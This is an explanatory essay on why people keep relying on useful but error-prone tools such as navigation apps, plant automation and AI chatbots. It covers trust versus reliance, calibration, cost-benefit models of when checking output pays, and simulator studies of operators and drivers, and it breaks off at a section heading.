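# Why people keep relying on useful tools they know to be unreliable

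## What it means to rely on a tool known to make errors

Route guidance, search engines, autopilots and AI chatbots all produce wrong outputs some of the time, and many users who have run into those errors keep using them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, examined this behaviour in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits long before large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) brought it into offices and homes. They still disagree about its cause. People may keep using a tool because the benefit they see in it outweighs the errors they know about, or because it works well again after a lapse.

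Suppose a driver follows her navigation app into a dead end. She loses ten minutes and knows the app was at fault. The next day she uses the same app again and takes the turns it suggests, but she also reads the road signs. There is no single answer to whether she still relies on the app, because she is doing several things at once.

*Continued use* means going back to a tool for further tasks after it has made an error, as when a driver reopens a navigation app that has given her a wrong direction. *Acceptance* means acting on or adopting a particular output, such as turning left because the app proposes it. *Checking* means testing an output against another source or one's own knowledge before acting on it, such as reading the road sign before turning. *Reliance* covers any behaviour that depends on a tool, including continued use and acceptance, whether or not the user checks the output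 first.

A person can easily show one of these behaviours without the others. The driver might open the app every morning for its estimate of her arrival time and ignore its turns. She might accept nearly every turn but check each one, so the app's errors seldom do her much harm. Another driver might accept just as many turns without checking any, and the two would look identical in the app's usage logs.

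Continuing to use a tool, accepting its advice and checking its output are different behaviours, so evidence about one is poor evidence about another. Usage figures measure continued use but do not show whether people believe what they read. Experiments in which participants accept or reject a piece of advice measure acceptance, but participants usually cannot abandon the tool, so the results do not show who would keep using it. Surveys about double-checking record what people say they do, which may differ from what they actually do. The measures can even move in opposite directions. After an error, someone may use the tool as often as before but check it more carefully, a sensible response that a count of sessions would miss.

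### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of how attitudes to a machine relate to behaviour. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. Earlier writers had variously treated trust as an expectation, a willingness to expose oneself to risk, and the risky act itself. Lee and See separated these using a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

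The driver believes that the app's map is out of date near her office. This belief makes her wary, which is an attitude. She still intends to use the app because she does not know the side streets, but her phone battery dies and she does not use it. Factors other than trust affect each step from belief to action. Lee and See list workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the tool, shortage of time, and *self-confidence*, a user's confidence in doing the task without the tool. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence tend to rely on the machine.

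Separating trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, turns the statement that people rely on tools they distrust into a claim that evidence could support or refute. If the two words meant the same thing, the statement would contradict itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, notes that a person may place little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the relationship between trust and reliance is not linear, and that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload, avoid risks or explore what it can do. Most of these reasons are forms of *perceived benefit*, which is what users believe they gain from a tool, whether or not measurements confirm it. Perceived benefit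 can therefore increase reliance without changing trust.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the *use* of automation, in which operators voluntarily switch it on or off, from its *misuse*, *disuse* and *abuse*. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they gave false alarms as a common cause. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Algorithm aversion, a term later researchers introduced, is a form of disuse in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative.

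Misuse and disuse mean relying on a tool too much or too little relative to what it can do. The standard for judging both is *calibration*, the match between how much a person relies on a tool and how reliable the tool is. Lee and See applied the term to trust. Their diagram shows capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical, with well-calibrated trust on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. The same comparison works for behaviour, with reliance in place of trust.

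They also described how precisely a person's trust can match what a system can do. A person whose trust has high functional specificity trusts some parts of a system more than others. If it has high temporal specificity, they adjust it from moment to moment as the system's performance changes. After the dead end, the driver may distrust the app near her office and trust it as much as ever on the motorway. If so, she has learned where the app is less reliable, and her continued use is better calibrated than it was before, even though she appears to have ignored the error.

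*Overreliance* means accepting wrong outputs or checking less than the risk warrants. The first part matches the usual definition in research on AI advice, which Ibrahim and colleagues give as adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. They insist that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. The second part is needed because outcomes depend partly on luck. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish reliance graded by its outcome from reliance graded by its strategy. A driver who never looks at signs but happens to receive a correct route has done nothing wrong if graded by outcome, though her strategy may be reckless. A careful driver who checks a sign that vandals have turned round ends up in the wrong street despite a good strategy. Grading by outcome is easier because an experimenter only needs to know which outputs were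 wrong. Grading a strategy also requires knowing how often the tool errs, how much harm an error does and how much effort checking takes, and researchers seldom know all three outside the laboratory.

Overreliance may often come from excessive trust, but *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, adds that it can also come from error or from a wish to avoid responsibility for a decision. For example, an employee who doesn't trust a chatbot may still pass on its answer so they can blame the chatbot if the answer is wrong.

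The *catch rate* is the share of a tool's errors that users detect before harm is done. Anyone who counts on users to find mistakes is treating them as a *safety layer*, one of several safeguards that are each expected to stop some of the errors the others miss. How much protection users provide depends on the catch rate. *Feedback* is information from outside the tool that shows whether its output was right. A driver sent down a dead end gets feedback within minutes, while someone relying on a chatbot's summary of a contract may get none about a wrong date for years.

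### What would show that usefulness overrides known errors

Every tool is imperfect, so the fact that people use imperfect tools proves little. Evidence for the stronger claim, that people rely on tools they know to be unreliable because those tools are useful, would have to meet five conditions.

1. The user noticed the error. If she did not, the unreliability was not known to her, and her reliance shows only that the error was hard to see. Lee and See describe how this can feed on itself: people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so that their trust keeps growing even while occasional faults occur.
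2. The tool did not improve between the error and the later reliance.
3. An alternative was available, such as another app, a paper map or the user's own judgement. A clerk whose employer has withdrawn the old system relies on the new one because she has to.
4. Reliance persisted, or fell and then returned, and the researchers observed which kind of reliance it was.
5. Reliance varied with benefit. Among people with the same experience of a tool's errors, those who stand to gain more from it should rely on it more. Without such a difference, habit would explain the behaviour equally well.

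Few studies can meet all of these requirements. In a laboratory, the experimenter controls when the tool fails and how much participants gain from using it, but participants typically have only an hour with an unfamiliar system and nothing of their own at stake. Field studies follow people who have real alternatives and deadlines, but nobody holds the tool constant during the study.

That weakness matters because the main rival explanation is about the tool's performance. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which a system returns to its former capability, from chronic ones, which leave it permanently worse. After an acute failure trust declines and then recovers. It does so gradually, and a first-order differential equation describes the course of it. In the simplest form,

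dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ

where T is the user's present trust, T* the level that the tool's current performance would support, and τ a time constant that sets how fast trust adjusts. Once someone has repaired the fault, the gap between T and T* shrinks exponentially: about 37% of it is left after one time constant and about 5% after three. Perceived benefit appears nowhere in the equation. If the driver's app gives her a week of good routes and she stops grumbling about it, the equation accounts for her recovery without any appeal to how useful she finds the app.

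According to Lee and See, trust in a tool with a chronic fault declines until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it, and people will rely on faulty automation if they knew of the fault beforehand. The same review reports that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one, which suggests that a fault people can anticipate is, for practical purposes, a smaller fault. An operator who knows that a gauge reads five degrees high, for example, can subtract five to get the correct reading. Reliance on a tool with a chronic fault therefore does not clearly show that usefulness outweighs known error. Stronger evidence would be a tool whose errors users know about but cannot predict, and which they still rely on more when it saves them more time or effort.

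### How reliable AI models are now

The rival explanation is especially strong for chatbots. Developers replace the underlying models every few months, so someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2024 and returned to it in 2026 was using a different product.

The best current models answer simple questions correctly nearly all the time, but they sometimes get questions wrong that they are able to answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and across the variants, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four tries was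 enough, all five scored 100%.

These figures don't measure how often models make errors in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in testing, so the exam over-represents known weak spots, and 73% of the wrong answers came from questions of visual perception. Someone who mainly wants help with emails will probably see fewer errors. A weaker model may make many more, since the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models.

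Even so, the single-try accuracy of 97% gives a rough idea of what a user experiences. She gets about three wrong answers, on average, for every hundred questions of this kind. That is enough for a regular user to learn that the tool makes errors, if she notices them, but she still gets long runs of good answers between errors. Her experience is therefore consistent with both explanations, and her continued use of the tool isn't enough to show which one applies.

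Researchers have explained such behaviour in four ways. First, people may sensibly judge that the time saved makes up for an occasional wrong answer, and that checking everything would be more trouble than the errors are. Second, they may defer to a machine, or stop watching it, out of bias or inattention. Third, their reliance may simply be calibrated to how well the tool has been performing, falling after a failure and rising after a run of successes. Fourth, they may keep using the tool because they feel able to do more than before, which is how Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interpret the habits of daily chatbot users.

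## When using, and not checking, a fallible tool pays

A user saves B minutes by giving a task to a tool instead of doing it by hand. A fraction p of the tool's outputs are wrong, and each error she doesn't catch takes L minutes to fix later. Checking an output before acting on it takes c minutes and catches a fraction d of the errors, which she then fixes in no extra time.

Counting work by hand as zero, the two ways of using the tool have these average values per task:

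unchecked use: B − pL

checked use: B − c − p(1 − d)L

Unchecked use is worth the time saved minus the expected loss from errors. With checking, she pays c every time, and only the errors that slip past the check, a fraction p(1 − d) of all outputs, cost her anything more. The difference between the two values is pdL − c, so checking pays only if

c < pdL

The right-hand side is the loss that an average check prevents. B no longer appears, so the time a tool saves doesn't affect whether it is worth checking. A tool that saves two hours needs the same checking as one that saves two minutes if their errors are equally frequent, harmful and easy to find. Someone who says she never verifies a chatbot's answers because it saves her so much time has explained why she uses it, but not why she doesn't check it. She could explain that by saying that its errors are rare or do little harm, or that checking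 is slow or ineffective.

### A better tool can let more errors through

Suppose a tool saves its user 20 minutes per task (B), but each uncaught error loses her 400 minutes (L). Checking an output takes 8 minutes (c) and catches 80% of errors (d). If the tool errs 5% of the time, using it without checking saves her nothing on average, because she loses 20 minutes per task to errors. If she checks, she spends 8 minutes checking and loses an average of 4 to uncaught errors, so she still saves 8 minutes per task. She therefore checks, and 1% of outputs are uncaught errors.

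Now suppose the developer brings the error rate down to 2%. Unchecked use is then worth 12 minutes and checked use 10.4, so she stops checking. Uncaught errors rise to 2% of outputs, twice the earlier rate, even though the tool errs less than half as often as before.

| Error rate p | Unchecked use (minutes) | Checked use (minutes) | Better choice | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20 | 4 | check | 2% |
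| 5% | 0 | 8 | check | 1% |
| 3% | 8 | 9.6 | check | 0.6% |
| 2% | 12 | 10.4 | do not check | 2% |
| 1% | 16 | 11.2 | do not check | 1% |
| 0.5% | 18 | 11.6 | do not check | 0.5% |

She stops checking when the tool's error rate, p, falls below c/(dL), here 2.5%. At that point the share of outputs that are uncaught errors jumps from 0.5% to 2.5%. The error rate then has to fall below 1% before she misses fewer errors than she did when the rate was 5% and she was checking.

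The user herself is better off each time the tool improves. This must be true if she judges the error rate p correctly, because she could keep her old habit and still gain from the better tool, and would change it only to gain more. As p falls from 5% to 2%, her losses from errors rise from 4 to 8 minutes per task, but she spends 8 fewer minutes checking.

Other writers have described the same dip. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* compares a self-driving car that needs correcting every day, which keeps its driver alert, with one that needs correcting one day in a hundred, whose driver relaxes, loses practice and crashes. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI gets better, so a person can produce less with a strong algorithm than with a weaker one. By the arithmetic above, though, even a fully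 alert and practised user with a correct estimate of p would stop checking.

Faster tools add to the pressure to skip checking, because checking becomes a larger share of the remaining work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates this with figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert took 404 minutes to do a task by hand, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes and reviewing a draft took 109 minutes. An expert who reviews every draft can therefore work at most 3.6 times as fast as before, however good the drafts are, while one who reviews none works about 90 times as fast if errors are ignored.

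### When giving up the tool is an option

The tool's usefulness matters again when the user decides whether to go back to manual work. In the example, using the tool and checking its output has no advantage over manual work at an error rate of 15%, and above that rate the user should do the task herself. A more useful tool would be worth using with checks at higher error rates.

B also limits how long a check can reasonably take, because checking can be the best of the three options only if c is less than dB, which is 16 minutes in the example. If a check takes longer, she does better at any error rate either to trust the output or to abandon the tool. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) has a similar result for readers who can ignore, trust or verify an AI's answer: verifying is never the best choice if it takes more than a certain amount of effort. A summary of a 300-page report comes close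 to this case if the only real check is to read the report. People who accept such a summary without reading the report may have ruled out checking as pointless and be choosing only between trusting the summary and doing without it.

### Checks of adjustable length

The jump in uncaught errors depends on the assumption that a check is all or nothing. Lijo's model lets the user decide how long to look. If an output contains an error, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each further minute of looking is less likely to turn something up than the last. She should stop when the chance that an undiscovered error remains has fallen to

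p† = κ/(L − R)

where R is the cost of repairing an error once found. That stopping point does not depend on how error-prone the tool was to begin with. With κ = 5 minutes, L = 600 and R = 10, p† is about 0.85%. A user whose tool errs 10% of the time should look for about 12 minutes, and one whose tool errs 2% of the time for about 4, and both let through 0.85%. Below p† she stops looking altogether, and uncaught errors fall in step with p.

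For a well-calibrated user who can adjust her checks in this way, a better tool makes the work faster without changing the rate of uncaught errors. The more alarming result, in which a better tool raises that rate, requires checks that are worth little when half done, such as opening the source document or rerunning a calculation. Lijo also found a mild version of this result for users who stop looking at the first error they find. Their rate of uncaught errors rises from 0.60% to 0.84% as the tool's error rate falls from 30% to 2%.

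*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how often to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to put into verification. Her pay-off rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks she delegates. So even though she can adjust how much she checks, she delegates either everything or nothing, and a tiny change in her skill or the AI's can switch her from one to the other. Better AI leads more workers to delegate. This can lower the quality of the work handed in by those who are poor at spotting errors, even though each of them is acting sensibly from her own point of view.

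Lijo ran an experiment to see which pattern a real checker follows, using an AI model as the checker. The model reviewed business briefs that each contained nine figures. Its instructions said that checking a figure took 3 minutes and missing an error lost 10 hours, so checking everything was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. In 96% of reviews the model checked either no figures or all nine, and it switched from none to all between error rates of 2% and 5%. This resembled the all-or-nothing model even where the graded one fitted the task better, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. The experiment is weak evidence about how people check, because it had no human participants and the AI was told how much time was at stake.

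### Where the calculation goes wrong

All these models assume the user knows p, B and L. If she overrates the tool, an improvement in it can leave her worse off. Suppose she believes its error rate is half what it really is. At a true rate of 6% she believes it is 3%, checks, and gains 7.2 minutes per task. The developer then cuts the rate to 4%. She now believes it is 2%, stops checking, and gains only 4 minutes, while uncaught errors rise from 1.2% of outputs to 4%. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, proved a similar general result. In their model, a larger AI always improves joint performance when people judge its capability correctly, improves it more slowly when they underrate it, and over some range makes it worse when they overrate it.

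In Lijo's graded model, underestimating a tool's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it by the same factor. In the example above, a user who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per task, provided the true rate is high enough that she still does some checking. She notices only a saving of about 12 minutes, because the extra errors are found later or by someone else. A user who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes to needless checking.

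People misjudge B as well. Qi and Wang cite a trial by the evaluation group METR in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them over 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, but still believed afterwards that they had saved time. If B is negative, the tool isn't worth using, however much people check its work.

L is even harder to learn when rare errors are severe. Suppose 99 of every 100 errors waste 100 minutes each and the other wastes 30,100. The average is 400, as in the worked example, but a user who has met twenty errors has an 82% chance of never having seen the severe kind. She will reasonably estimate L at 100, which raises the error rate at which checking is worthwhile from 2.5% to 10%. If the tool's error rate is between those two figures, she will stop checking it when she should continue. The average is also a poor guide for someone who could not survive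 the one large loss.

#### Losses that fall on other people

The user considers only the part of L that she bears. If a quarter of the 400 minutes falls on her and the rest on colleagues or clients, she too will check only when the error rate is above 10%. At 5%, she uses the tool without checking and gains 15 minutes, compared with 11 if she checked. Counting everyone's time, her choice gains nothing, while checking would have gained 8 minutes.

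Lijo describes two analysts who use the same model to draft a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One compares the draft with company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Any manager who never hears about the two wrong figures would favour the second analyst, who is faster.

Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with a numerical example of this conflict. The worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Given what success and failure are worth to her, she gains by delegating without checking once the task would take her more than 1.4 units of effort. Her employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of her effort, so the employer loses from unchecked delegation at every effort level in the example. Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one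 clinician's readings of 38 medical cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when using AI, but took about a third less time with AI. The gap in accuracy is only two cases, so this mainly shows how the model can be applied to data.

Employers could pay people to check, but this gets more expensive as tools improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models the share of correct outputs as 1 − p(1 − d), in the notation used here, and proves that when pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. In the simple model, this is because a check raises the chance of a correct output by only pd, so a bonus for correct work has to exceed c/(pd) to make checking worthwhile. For an 8-minute check, that is 200 minutes' pay at an error rate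 of 5%, and 10,000 minutes' pay at 0.1%. The paper credits the original version of this paradox to Bastani and Cachon.

Errors can also spread. *AI-Augmented Research* points out that everyone who reads the same AI summary gets the same mistake. The readers therefore all incur losses at once, and comparing notes won't expose the mistake because their notes will agree.

#### Checks that get worse, and checks that teach

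The catch rate d tends to fall as errors become rarer, because human inspectors miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that very accurate output can therefore become harder to verify. In the worked example, a tool with a 3% error rate is worth checking when d is 0.8. If the rarity of errors lowers d to 0.6, the average check prevents 7.2 minutes of loss but takes 8, so she should stop checking. Total harm also depends on volume. If AI triples the number of applications that a review agency receives and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

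Skill at checking also fades when nobody needs it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that has an automatic checker and must decide how much to spend on human expertise. A better checker reduces how much each unit of human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation invests less in that skill. This saves money on average but leaves the organisation with less skilled staff when the checker fails.

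In the formulas, a check is useful only for the output being checked, but checking also helps the user estimate p. Unless a user who has stopped checking gets feedback some other way, she can't tell whether the tool's error rate has risen from 2% to 6%. According to Qi and Wang, de Véricourt and Gurkan showed that people who supervise a machine may for this reason never learn whether it is better than they are.

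Learning the error rate, p, takes a long time. To be 95% confident that a tool errs less often than the 2.5% at which checking stops being worthwhile, she would have to find no errors in 119 consecutive outputs, or about 150 if her checks catch only 80% of errors. At 8 minutes each, 150 checks take 20 hours. Lijo, who proposed this test, needed 352 clean drafts for the stricter threshold in *Counting the Bandages*. With a chatbot, she has to start counting again each time the developer replaces the model. Occasional spot checks are therefore worth more than c < pdL implies, because they also help her estimate p. A user who has stopped checking entirely has usually done too few checks to know that stopping was justified.

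The formulas also give each minute a fixed value. Qi and Wang's worker has limited time and a supply of further projects, so effort spent on one is unavailable for the next. A more useful tool raises c for this worker, because the eight minutes spent checking would complete more work elsewhere. Usefulness then counts against checking, but only for people who have another task waiting.

### Usefulness, monitoring and effort as explanations

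Research on office software, machine monitoring and AI advice has produced three accounts of reliance that correspond to different parts of this model.

The technology acceptance model concerns the decision to use a tool. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) developed questionnaires on perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use and tested them on 152 users of four computer programs. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which someone believes that a system "would enhance his or her job performance" (as worded in the reference entry *Technology Acceptance Model*). It correlated at 0.63 with people's reported use of a program and at 0.85 with their expected use. Ease of use correlated less strongly, at 0.45 and 0.59, and Davis's regressions suggested that it may work mainly by making a program seem more useful.

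These correlations are strong, but they are probably inflated because the same people rated the program's usefulness and reported how much they used it. Someone who has just called a program useful is unlikely to say that she never opens it. A later test, *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, replaced self-reports with records of actual use. A more serious problem is that usefulness ratings presumably already account for errors. A program that often makes mistakes does less for job performance, so a user's rating of its usefulness is closer to B − pL than to B. Davis's result therefore can't show whether usefulness outweighs known errors, since it fits a user who tolerates many errors for a large benefit as well as one who has hardly noticed any. The model also doesn't cover checking, because it predicts only who will open the program and not what they do with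 the output.

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators watch machines, asked how much checking is enough. Investigators often call an operator complacent when she misses a fault. In a 2000 passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki objected that this blames the operator for what may be poor system design. Investigators need to know how often she should have looked before they can call her complacent.

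Suppose a machine fails once in 100 hours, each hour of unnoticed failure loses 400 minutes of work, and a glance at the gauge takes half a minute. Glancing every half hour minimizes the total time lost to checking and unnoticed failures. An operator who keeps exactly to that schedule will still miss two out of three faults that clear themselves within ten minutes, so those misses don't show that she relies on the machine too much.

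Comparing real data with such a standard can change the conclusion about whether people are complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked out the best way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task, and compared it with what participants in earlier experiments had done. Those with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made it less so. The best strategy in that simulation was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the half-hour example rarer failures would justify fewer glances. The right amount of checking therefore has to be worked out for each task.

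The cost-benefit account of overreliance applies this reasoning to AI advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that overreliance is a strategic choice, though one that people may make without noticing. They were responding to the view that people accept wrong AI advice because of biases they can hardly help. In their account, a person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or simply rely on it, and she weighs the benefit of each option against the mental effort it takes. For example, people seldom send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would have serious consequences.

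In the terms used above, the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues is mostly about c and L. It predicts less overreliance when the stakes rise or checking gets easier, predictions they tested with maze puzzles. It also suggests why explanations of an AI's answer have often failed to reduce overreliance. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, c has not fallen. Trust matters more in their account than the formulas suggest, because a user's estimate of p depends largely on how much she trusts the tool. The value of doing without the tool depends on her self-confidence, so simulator experiments measure trust and self-confidence together.

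Newer models include the same trade-off. The simulated users in *PA-User* (2026) accept, verify or discard each item depending on their trust in it, the effort they have left and the stakes, which the model sets at 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for everyday explanations. If the stakes are zero, they accept everything. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) also includes the choice of tool. In its numerical example, one AI model gives false answers 20% of the time and a more expensive one does so 13% of the time. If fewer than about a quarter of users have much to lose from a false answer, using the cheaper AI model and checking more is better overall. Above that share, buying the more accurate one is better.

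People differ in how often they check a tool, and *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) offers evidence that the stakes and the time and effort of checking don't explain all of the difference. The study gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and let them look things up elsewhere. Whether they checked depended mainly on existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer they got. Some people always checked and others never did, although the error rate was the same for everyone.

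A defender of the cost-benefit account can reply that the participants held different beliefs about p. Some of those who always checked did assume, wrongly, that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. The reply is fair, but if each person may have their own values of p, c and L, the account can explain any pattern of checking after the fact. It becomes testable when an experimenter changes one of those quantities, holds the others constant and sees whether people check more or less.

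## Simulator experiments with automation, robots and route guidance

Simulator experiments should be able to show whether people go back to a fallible tool because it is useful or because it has started working properly again. But a tool becomes more useful when it becomes more accurate, so if an experimenter introduces errors and then removes them, both explanations predict that people will come back. Few experimenters have separated the two explanations by keeping a tool equally unreliable while letting some users gain more from it than others.

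### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. Three automatic controllers each handled part of the process, and the operators could choose between automatic and manual control.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with this plant. In the first, operators' trust fell and then returned gradually over several trials, as the equation in Lee and See describes, though Lee and See note that it did not recover fully. They suggest that operators who had taken over by hand could no longer watch the automation at work, so they had little chance to learn that it had improved. This would not apply to every tool, since a driver who distrusts a traffic report can still see whether it was right when she reaches the road.

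A fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. When operators lost trust in a controller, they used it less and monitored it more often.

In an experiment published with Moray in 1994, Lee also asked operators how confident they were in their own manual control. Trust alone did not predict when they would use the automation. They tended to use it when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and to work by hand when their self-confidence was higher. A statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's general bias for or against automation explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used each controller. Part of that fit must come from the individual biases, so trust and self-confidence explain less by themselves.

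Trust minus self-confidence is a rough measure of perceived benefit. An operator who expects to do badly by hand has more to gain from an unreliable controller than one who expects to do well. But the measure leaves out the time and effort that automation saves, and it depends on what people believe about their own skill. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

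One result from the plant is evidence against explaining reliance by usefulness alone. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, although this should have made automation more attractive. The rest continued manually, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. They may not have realised how badly they were doing, or they may have wanted to stay in charge during an emergency. Operators did, however, switch from automatic to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible.

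### Wrong traffic reports

Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz published an experiment on route guidance in 1997, and the full account is in the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998). Forty-eight drivers who knew Seattle sat in front of two screens. One played video of the road ahead, and the other was a touch-screen map on which they chose their route and asked for traffic reports. Each driver made four trips, two from downtown Seattle to a shopping centre in Bellevue and two through "New City", which the researchers had made by rotating the Seattle road network 90 degrees and filling it with video of other roads. The two cities were therefore equally complicated, but the drivers knew only Seattle.

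Each trip had seven links, or stretches of road. On the first two trips, every traffic report was accurate. On the other two, one group of drivers received accurate reports on five of the seven links (71%) and another group on three (43%). Each trip began with a possible bonus of $15. Drivers lost between 5 cents and $2.14 for every link that was not on the fastest route, and half of what remained each time they ran into heavy traffic. After each link, they rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 100.

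Trust fell after a wrong report and rose again on later links where the reports were right, though it recovered less fully in the 43% group. The wrong reports came on links 2 and 6 for one group and on links 2, 4, 5 and 6 for the other, so every trip ended with a right report. The bonus rules, the roads and the purpose of the trip stayed the same throughout, so only the accuracy of the reports explains why trust rose and fell within a trip.

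The researchers also compared harmful errors, which sent drivers into a jam on a road reported as clear, with harmless ones, which warned of heavy traffic on a road that turned out to be clear. Average trust was 68.8 after harmful errors and 71.3 after harmless ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that drivers based their trust on whether the reports were right and took little account of the money they lost. The comparison is imperfect, however, because drivers could discover a harmless error only by entering a road the system had warned them about, which meant they had already gone against the warning or found no better road.

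#### The familiar city and the unfamiliar one

Kantowitz and his colleagues measured drivers' acceptance of the system by subtracting their self-confidence from their trust in it. By that measure, drivers still accepted the system at 71% accuracy. At 43%, their self-confidence exceeded their trust, and the researchers concluded that drivers preferred their own judgement, especially in Seattle. The measure reflects drivers' attitude to the system, not whether they acted on a particular report.

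It is also reasonable for drivers to trust their own judgement over a system that is right 43% of the time. The reports described traffic as either light or heavy, so a coin toss would have been right half the time. The system was then neither reliable nor useful, so a driver's decision to stop believing it can't show whether reliability or usefulness mattered to her.

The comparison between the cities is more informative because it comes closest to varying the benefit of the traffic reports while holding their reliability fixed. The reports were equally accurate in both cities, but someone who knows the streets has less to gain from them than a visitor does. Average trust was about the same in the two cities. Self-confidence was higher in Seattle, the familiar city, at 76.6 against 71.7. When reports were inaccurate, self-confidence exceeded trust only in Seattle. Drivers therefore rated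 the unreliable system above their own judgement only in the city where they needed it, as the usefulness explanation predicts.

The drivers' behaviour supports that explanation only weakly. When all the reports were right, drivers lost $10.34 per trip in Seattle and $8.67 in New City, which suggests that they followed the reports less closely in the city they knew. But they asked for about as many reports in Seattle as in New City (32.3 and 29.8 per trip). They may have valued the reports equally in both cities but been reluctant to give up a favourite road in Seattle.

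Wrong reports also could not reduce the bonus by much, because drivers lost an average of about $9.50 per trip even with perfect information and could lose no more than $13 on any trip.

#### Asking an unreliable system more questions

Drivers requested 27.3 reports per trip when the information was accurate and 34.8 when it was not. The researchers thought this a reasonable response to uncertainty, since a driver who can't be sure about one road looks up several others. Drivers were therefore seeking more information from a system they had just caught making mistakes. All the extra reports came from that same system, so requesting them was not checking in the usual sense.

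The increase is weaker evidence about voluntary use than it seems. Drivers had to ask about each link before entering it, so even a driver who had lost all faith in the system had to consult it at least seven times per trip. The other requests, about 20 per trip at first and 28 later, were optional but carried no penalty. Everyone also took the inaccurate trips last, and no group received accurate reports on all four trips, so the researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from the errors and how much from practice with the touch screen.

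Drivers did have to pay in an earlier experiment with the same simulator, summarised in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Driver Reaction to Unreliable Traffic Information* (1995). Each report cost 10 cents, and the reports were either always right or right 77% of the time. Drivers spent the same amount on both. This is better evidence that people will keep using a tool they know to be wrong about a quarter of the time, because trust in the 77% reports fell after each bad link and recovered after good ones. But 10 cents was little compared with the $13.59 that could be at stake on a trip, and the same spending at a dollar per report would have been stronger evidence.

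All of these drivers also began with two trips on which the system made no errors. Lee and See, citing work by Fox and Boehm-Davis, report that trust is more resilient when a system starts out reliable and gets worse than when it starts badly and improves. The drivers may therefore have trusted this system more than they would have trusted a real product that made errors on its first day.

#### When people can refuse the help

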